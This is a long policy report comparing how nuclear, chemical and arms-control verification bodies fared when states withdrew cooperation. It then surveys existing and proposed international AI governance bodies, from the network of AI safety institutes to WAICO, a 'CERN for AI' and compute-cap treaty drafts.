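North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that inspectors soon found a mismatch between the plutonium North Korea had declared and the waste from producing it, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to visit two sites that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused, saying that these were military buildings, according to a UN account.

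In February 1993 the IAEA's director-general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, a procedure for cases that routine visits cannot resolve. North Korea refused again and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to ask North Korea to comply. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

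For the next year North Korea let inspectors maintain their seals and cameras but not carry out full inspections. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel could have shown whether it was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed, or whether the operators had already removed an earlier one and perhaps extracted plutonium from it. The way they unloaded the fuel destroyed this evidence. The board cut off most technical assistance on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

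In October 1994 an agreement with the United States prevented a complete break between North Korea and the IAEA. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and related plants in return for new power reactors and fuel oil. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to check the freeze, but 17 rounds of technical talks failed to settle the original question about plutonium.

In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December. Five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It reported its first nuclear test in 2006. Inspectors returned under a new deal in 2007 but left again in April 2009.

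The agency says it "has never had the complete picture" of North Korea's programme, but it knew the country's declaration was wrong thirteen years before the first nuclear test. It has also continued to monitor the programme from outside the country. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). The building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. But the identification relied on photographs that North Korea chose to publish, and pictures of centrifuges do not show how much uranium they have enriched.

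### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted unusually close monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures in February 2021. It agreed to leave the cameras running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal until the parties revived the deal.

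That compromise lasted 16 months. An incident at one workshop in June 2021 damaged some equipment and destroyed data. On 8 June 2022, the day the IAEA's board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation, Iran told the agency to remove the cameras, and inspectors began taking them down the next day. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back in place within three or four weeks. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* quoted the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that failure to restore it in that time would be a "fatal blow". The parties never revived the deal. The gap in the agency's knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production is now almost six years long.

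Storing the recordings in Iran was the weak point. The IAEA could use them only if Iran later agreed, and any damage to the site could have destroyed them. If the equipment had sent its data to Vienna as it recorded, the IAEA would have kept everything recorded up to the point when Iran stopped it.

Ordinary inspections of Iran's declared uranium continued until the war of June 2025. The sequence of events comes mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi:

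- On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day.
- On 13 June, when inspectors were due to visit that plant, Israel began bombing Iran. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.
- On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
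- On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another critical resolution.
- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped all its verification work in Iran for a second time.

Little inspection has continued since then. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September 2026. Its working reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade, so the plant is one of the least worrying sites in Iran's nuclear programme.

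The agency's knowledge of the rest is detailed but out of date. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Inspectors had themselves verified all but eight kilograms of the 60% material. The IAEA now cannot say how much of the total still exists, in what form or where. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran kept some of its most enriched material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60% stockpile probably survived the strikes of 2025. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

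In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This November it said discussions could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

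Iran has a point, because two other members of the IAEA bombed sites the agency was responsible for inspecting, and Grossi has said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the visits to Bushehr show that inspections are possible when Iran wants them. Iran's agreement also requires it to submit a written report on the damaged sites and their uranium, which would not put inspectors at risk.

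Such a report would tell Iran's enemies what survived and where. Iran has complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the IAEA must keep its data confidential. A state that expects an attack may see an accurate inventory as a list of targets, and the IAEA cannot guarantee that the sites will not be bombed, even if it promises to keep its records secret.

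### How the chemical weapons organisation outvoted Russia

The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up the weapons it declared, but chemical attacks continued. At first the OPCW could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint inquiry with the UN could name those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the inquiry's renewal in the Security Council.

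Other governments then moved the question to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session on 29 May 2018, and more than 64 countries approved the request, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. When the session opened on 26 June, members had to vote even on the agenda, which passed with 98 in favour, according to the OPCW's official report. They defeated five amendments and then empowered the OPCW to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

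Under the convention, members are supposed to seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority when that fails. Only votes for and against count, so Britain's proposal passed with 77%. If the OPCW had required two-thirds of all its members, as CERN did for ending its agreement with Russia, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and fallen far short.

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018), Russia expressed its "categorical disagreement" and objected to initiatives that it said would politicise and divide the organisation. Russia also argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, which would have restored Russia's veto.

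The dispute resumed that November. Russia and China proposed a decision that Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) described as an apparent attempt to obstruct the new arrangements. Reuters (2018) reported that members rejected it by 82 votes to 30, and that Russia and its allies also challenged the budget, forcing the first budget vote in the organisation's history. The budget passed. A conference to review the whole convention ended without an agreed document because Syria and others objected to the wording on Syria's attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018).

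Russia's actions against the OPCW went beyond voting. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

The new investigation team issued its first report in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria had refused to let the team in, so it worked from interviews, samples, weapon fragments and satellite images. It later blamed Syrian forces for the attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but Syria still had to accept inspections. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back.

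Russia also lost influence in November 2023, when it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, on which it had sat since the organisation began in 1997. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine took the eastern European seats available that year. Russia is still a member with the same duties and can vote in the full conference.

This is the most encouraging of the cases, but outvoting Russia over an ally is easier than inspecting Russia itself. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member has demanded one of Russia, even after Britain accused it of the Salisbury nerve agent poisoning in 2018. The team that investigated Syria also had help from witnesses and governments who wanted it to succeed.

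### Monitoring stations without a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and eight of them, including China and the United States, had not ratified it when Russia reconsidered its position in 2023. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has operated provisionally since the 1990s.

The Russian parliament voted to cancel its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT) on 18 October 2023, and President Putin signed the law on 2 November. The government said it wanted the same treaty status as the United States. The law removed only the article on ratification and kept those on cooperation with the monitoring system, according to ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty CTBT*. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, noted in *Statement by Dr Robert Floyd*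 that Russia had promised to keep running its stations, share their data with all states and remain a member of the CTBTO's preparatory commission.

Russia has good reasons to keep its word. It hosts 32 of the 321 planned stations, whose locations help detect tests in North Korea, China and Iran, according to The Moscow Times' *Why Russia Deratifying Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Doesn't Mean Imminent Disaster* (2025). In return, it receives data from other countries' stations, including those in the United States. A country that stopped sending data would risk losing more information than it withheld.

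But host countries run the stations, so they can turn them off. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped transmitting. One of them was in Dubna, where CERN's remaining Russian partner is based. Russia said sending the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed transmitting, but the episode suggests that a host may stop sending data that would embarrass it.

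Hiding a large underground test this way would be much harder, because its seismic waves reach stations in other countries. The network detected all six North Korean tests, although North Korea never signed the treaty. It can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Floyd (2026) in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. He told reporters in April 2026 that "we are way less confident" below that size, according to Rudaw.

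That limit has already mattered. The United States has accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and muffling its seismic signal. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that China called this an outright lie, and that Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Both the accusation and Floyd's statement could be true if the explosion was small enough. The CTBTO cannot confirm or rule out the charge, because members can't ask for an inspection of the site until the treaty is in force.

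### New START had inspectors but no inspectorate

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries inspected each other, with up to 18 visits a year each. Inspectors could, for example, choose a missile and count its warheads. The countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles and bombers moved.

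The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. That November, Russia called off a meeting to discuss the dispute. On 21 February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, although Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding most of its own data and notifications.

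In the last full data exchange, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. After that, each side had to estimate the other's forces from satellites and other intelligence. In early 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit at times in 2024, but could not be sure. Inspections would have let it check a sample of Russia's forces, though some doubt would have remained.

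New START allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The treaty had created only a joint commission in which both governments had to agree. When Russia stopped taking part, there was no director-general to protest or keep publishing reports, and no independent staff to carry on without Russia.

### Sensors, votes and consent

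The three organisations and New START differ in ways that help to explain what each could still do.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the sensors | The agency owns its seals and cameras, but the state controls the site | Inspectors take samples and can use evidence from outside | Host countries run stations that send data to Vienna | Each side used its own inspectors and satellites |
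| How it decides | Usually a majority of board members voting | Consensus if possible, then two-thirds of those voting | Consensus if possible, then two-thirds of those voting | Both governments had to agree |
| Can it report without the accused state's consent? | Yes | Yes, and since 2018 it can name culprits in Syria | It shares data with its members, who judge them | It had no independent body to report |
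| What remained after the break | Old measurements, satellite images, some visits | Investigation from outside, then renewed access | Monitoring of larger explosions | Satellites and other intelligence |

Who operates the sensors matters most when the evidence exists only inside the suspect's territory. North Korea could cut a seal and Iran could order cameras removed, but neither could stop an earthquake sensor in another country. The CTBTO has this advantage partly because a large explosion, unlike a stockpile of uranium, shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away.

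A consensus rule would have let the accused state or its friends block almost every finding. The IAEA's board passed its most recent resolution on Iran in June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the published text, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). Those 21 votes were a comfortable majority of those voting but less than two-thirds of the board's 35 members. The resolution stresses that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, dismissed the resolution as sponsored by the United States and sided with a joint statement that Russia had delivered.

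Votes against a member also seem to reduce inspectors' access. North Korea quit the IAEA three days after a critical resolution. Iran ordered cameras removed on the day of one such vote and later ended the Cairo agreement on the day of another. The resolutions may have been pretexts, and Iranian officials had declared the Cairo agreement void before the vote. But a board that records a breach should expect to lose some access as a result.

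Permanent bodies were also harder for a single member to end than temporary ones. Russia ended the joint inquiry on Syria by blocking its renewal, and in March 2024 it did the same to the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. It could not end the IAEA or the OPCW that way, because neither needs the Security Council to renew it. Similarly, CERN's agreement with Dubna survived because it continued unless enough members voted to stop it.

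### Does inspection last only while great powers want it?

Sceptics can find plenty of support in this record. Inspectors stayed in North Korea until its bargain with the United States collapsed. Their extra access in Iran ended after the United States abandoned the 2015 deal. New START failed when relations between its two members broke down over Ukraine. In each case the inspectors had done their work competently but lost access anyway.

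The great powers have also stopped backing the inspectors' findings. Russia voted for several rounds of UN sanctions on North Korea after 2006, but its officials now call the country's nuclear disarmament a "closed issue", according to an EU (2026) statement to the IAEA's board. The United States bombed Iran to try to stop its enrichment, which helped to end the inspections that would have shown whether the bombing had worked. A verification body can report a breach to the Security Council, but the Council may not act if the state responsible is a permanent member or is protected by one.

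The verification bodies outlived their disputes with members and left a record of who had broken the rules. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year of its first inspections. The OPCW investigated the Assad government without its permission and still had its staff and files when a new government opened the country. The CTBTO has worked for almost three decades under a treaty that is not in force. If inspectors return to Iran, they will have a precise figure from June 2025 to compare with what they find.

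The sceptics are right that inspectors' access depends largely on great-power support, and no inspectorate has forced its way back into a country determined to keep it out. They are less convincing when they treat the loss of access as the end of verification. Although North Korea got the bomb, which the inspections were meant to prevent, the IAEA's early warning gave other governments years to act. They used some of that time to negotiate a freeze that stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

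## Which international AI safety bodies exist or are proposed, and what holds them together?

The international AI bodies that exist in late 2026 compare testing methods, review research or advise governments. None can inspect an AI company or order a member to stop a project. Most hold together because governments find them useful and taking part requires little of them. Two have treaties, one from the Council of Europe and one from a group led by China, but at the last count neither had enough ratifications to take effect. Bodies with real powers over AI development exist only as proposals, and few of the proposals cover what would happen if a member left.

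### The network of government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The institutes were to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. Other governments set up similar offices, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten initial members did not include China. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to the network's mission statement (2024).

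All three names changed within about a year. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Although it belongs to an international network, it also took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

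The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States was its first chair.

The network has done fairly well by the tests applied earlier to CERN and the space station. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members when the network was renamed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that they have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in testing. But the network's purpose has narrowed from the founders' aim of advancing AI safety to what it now describes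 as the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

The narrowing may have helped keep the United States in the network. American officials who disliked the word "safety" could still see a use for shared testing methods, and the network had no binding rules for them to object to.

### Two scientific reviews

Governments at Bletchley Park also asked for a shared review of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations, have nominated people to its advisory panel.

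The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 with American backing. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to back the second edition. It still came out in February 2026, because publication did not require every government's approval.

The United Nations has set up a second review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which was adopted without a vote and also set up a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel covers only civilian uses of AI, and its annual report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

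The agreement among governments had ended by the time the panel's members were appointed. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

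The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said the expert managed a leading state-owned bank.

The United States lost the vote on the panel and could not block it, because it has no veto in the General Assembly. But the panel relies largely on the UN's existing staff and resources, and the United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, so it could weaken the panel's support by paying late. The experts' terms run until 11 February 2029, when the Assembly will have to appoint members again.

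### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

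Countries that join the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report regularly on what they have done. The duties apply fully to public authorities, but each country can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention exempts national security activities and most research and development, so it would do little to restrain a government or company training a dangerous new model.

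The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratifications. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. EU countries are taking part through the Union, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

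The United States signed the treaty under the Biden administration, but the signature commits the country to very little without ratification. The Trump administration has had no need to withdraw, because it can leave the treaty unratified.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members,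 Xinhua reported. Kenya, one of the founding members, also belongs to the Western-led network of institutes.

The text of the agreement creating WAICO was not yet public when the Hungarian site Ludovika examined the new body in July. The best account of the agreement's terms comes from Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training people in poorer countries, matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, and coordinating rules and technical standards. Addressing the risks of AI is one of its four purposes, but Magliveras does not list inspection among its tasks.

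WAICO's council will seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China has no formal veto. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. With the original 29 signatories as members, 20 would have to attend, and as few as 14 could carry a decision.

WAICO's members will owe assessed contributions, based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses to divide its costs. Countries have traditionally chosen their own class at the postal union, while CERN's members cannot choose their level of contribution. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its council approves, and may earn income from projects. A member can leave with at least a year's written notice, as a partner in the space station can.

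The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Magliveras warns that if few other countries ratify, WAICO could start with so few members that it would hardly count as an international organisation. Because signing required little of the founders, the number of countries that ratify and pay will measure support much better than the number that signed.

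Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a rule-setting body. China's leaders have stressed development and offered training to poorer countries. Many members probably joined for these benefits, which could hold the organisation together for as long as China provides them.

### Which bodies would feel a change of government first?

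| Body | Legal basis | Funding | What it may demand | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Joint statements, no treaty | Each institute pays for its own work | Nothing binding | Stops taking part |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Government decision | British government budget | Nothing; companies give access voluntarily | Not applicable: ministers can redirect or close it |
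| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Commerce department decision | Yearly appropriations | Nothing; companies give access voluntarily | Not applicable: the department can redirect or close it |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mandate from the 2023 summit | Mainly the British government | Nothing; countries nominate advisers | Declines to back the next edition |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Largely existing UN resources | Nothing binding | No membership to give up; a state can stay away |
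| Council of Europe convention | Treaty of 2024, awaiting ratifications | Council of Europe budget, plus payments from outside parties | National safeguards and regular reports | Written notice, effective after about three months |
| WAICO | Treaty of 2026, awaiting ratifications | Assessed contributions, gifts and project income | Yearly contributions | At least one year's written notice |

A change of government would affect the national institutes immediately, because ministers created both without dedicated legislation. The American institute lost part of its original mandate on 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day in office, when he revoked the executive order behind much of its work. But neither institute closed, and the British one also continued when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024.

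The network and the *International AI Safety Report* now depend more on Britain than on the United States. Britain coordinates the network and provides the report's secretariat, and both have continued despite a sceptical American government. If a future British government lost interest, another member would have to take over both jobs quickly, but no treaty requires anyone to do so.

The UN panel is better protected, because a single government can refuse to cooperate but cannot end it. The Council of Europe's convention would change slowly, since a country that had ratified it would have to give notice and probably also amend its own laws before anything happened in practice. WAICO depends most on China, its founder and host, which is unlikely to change government but could lose interest in paying for it.

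Private arrangements now give outsiders closer access to advanced AI than any of these bodies has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six staff of the testing organisation METR work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) reports agreements with METR and three other groups. The companies granted this access voluntarily, and no treaty would stop them from ending it.

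### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have little in common beyond shared public computing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025 to describe a partnership with industry to build very large computing centres in Europe. Her main aim was to help European researchers and companies compete.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. Governments would give it enough computing power and engineers to do safety research on a scale that universities cannot afford. It would also study the most advanced models, with permission from the companies that own them. Ho and colleagues warned that the companies might refuse for commercial or security reasons, and that the project might draw safety researchers away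 from the companies building the models.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a more detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Its laboratory would own its computing centres and develop advanced, trustworthy AI. EU countries would form the core, with partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. The think tank put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. On average, that is about eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay.

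Neither plan includes a draft withdrawal clause. The omission matters more for the second plan, because a partner that left in the third year could leave the others with a larger bill than any departing member has left CERN.

### An inspectorate for AI

The best-known proposal for an "IAEA for AI" came from OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need an international authority for AI projects above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used or stored a model. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to the idea.

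Such an agency would own inspection equipment and data but no advanced AI. It would need both the United States and China as members to be of much use. The OpenAI proposal was a short essay and did not discuss how a government could leave, or how the other members would respond if a government expelled the inspectors.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave more thought to why a country would remain a member. They proposed an international organisation that would check whether each country regulated its own AI companies properly, and certify the countries that did. Members would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or export chips and other specialised inputs to them.

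A country that quit or stopped enforcing the rules would therefore lose customers and supplies. The IAEA has no comparable penalty of its own. Losing trade would be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but a weaker one to a country that makes its own and has a large home market. China is moving in that direction.

### One developer for everybody

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a single laboratory, MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Member states would pay for the laboratory, guard it closely and share the benefits. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a limit on computing power, although companies could still build narrower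 systems.

A laboratory without competitors could work more slowly. Much of the worry about AI safety comes from companies and countries cutting corners to stay ahead, and a monopoly would remove the pressure to do so if everybody respected it. But if the laboratory made a serious mistake, or one government gained control of it, no rival could offer an alternative.

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed no terms for leaving. A former member would know much about how the laboratory built its systems and would have a strong reason to start its own programme. The ban on other developers would have to apply to countries that left, because otherwise leaving would be the easiest way around it.

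### The satellite model

Intelsat began in 1964 as an American-led partnership to own and run communications satellites. Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) proposed it as a model for governing AGI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, written for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They wanted an arrangement that the leading country might accept. A body with one vote per state would require the United States to give up control of its most valuable technology. A partnership like Intelsat would let it keep the largest say while sharing ownership and benefits with other countries.

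Members of Intelsat invested in the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with about 61%. Other countries accepted this because only the United States could then build and launch the system. They later negotiated better terms in permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40%.

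An AI version of Intelsat would own the most advanced models and the computing centres that trained them. The founders would probably be the United States and allies that supplied money or essential parts of the chip industry. China would be unlikely to join at first, just as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

Intelsat's permanent agreements had more rules on leaving than most AI proposals do. A government could withdraw with three months' notice, and the other members could in effect expel one that broke its obligations by treating it as having withdrawn. Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international system, to avoid causing Intelsat serious economic harm. An AI partnership would need a much stricter version of that rule, because a former member with its own models could threaten the others' security as well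 as their income.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001, leaving a small intergovernmental body to oversee its public service duties. The satellites kept working, but governments no longer jointly owned them. A similar privatization of an AI developer owned by several governments would hand the technology to private shareholders, which many supporters of international control want to avoid.

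### A treaty that caps training

The most restrictive proposals would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues proposed banning any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, its 2023 model. Developers could carry out runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations only under monitoring.

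The treaty would require members to put all but the smallest groups of specialised chips in declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them. The limit for undeclared groups is as low as sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a couple of servers. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods could make the cap useless. The treaty body would not own any AI laboratory.

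The United States and China would have to lead the agreement, and other countries could join. Both countries would give up a race in which their companies have invested heavily. The American government has shown no interest in such an agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

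The MIRI draft has the most demanding exit terms of these proposals. A country would have to give a year's notice and spend that year helping the other members confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it refused, they could act to stop it, possibly with sabotage or force. A government that left in order to build a forbidden system would have little reason to cooperate, so the clause would depend on whether the other members were willing to do this to a country as powerful as the United States or China.

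## How far does the comparison with physics, fusion and space hold for AI?

The comparison holds fairly well for a joint AI research project among allies, but poorly for an agreement between the United States and China to limit what they build. The three projects lasted partly because their partners needed each other's parts and had put a lot of money into one machine. It also helped that the results had limited military or commercial value, that scientists knew each other across borders, and that the work moved slowly. AI has some of these features, but the most useful one, dependence on each other's parts, exists mainly between countries that are already allies.

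### Who depends on whom for chips?

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory. If these countries ran a joint AI project, they could have the kind of mutual dependence that held the space station together, because a member that left would need many years to replace what the others supplied.

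The dependence between the United States and China is much more one-sided. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's six million, and its newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore roughly 25 times as large, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

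The gap also shows in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases the Huawei figure partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and the true number could be from 36,000 to 141,000.

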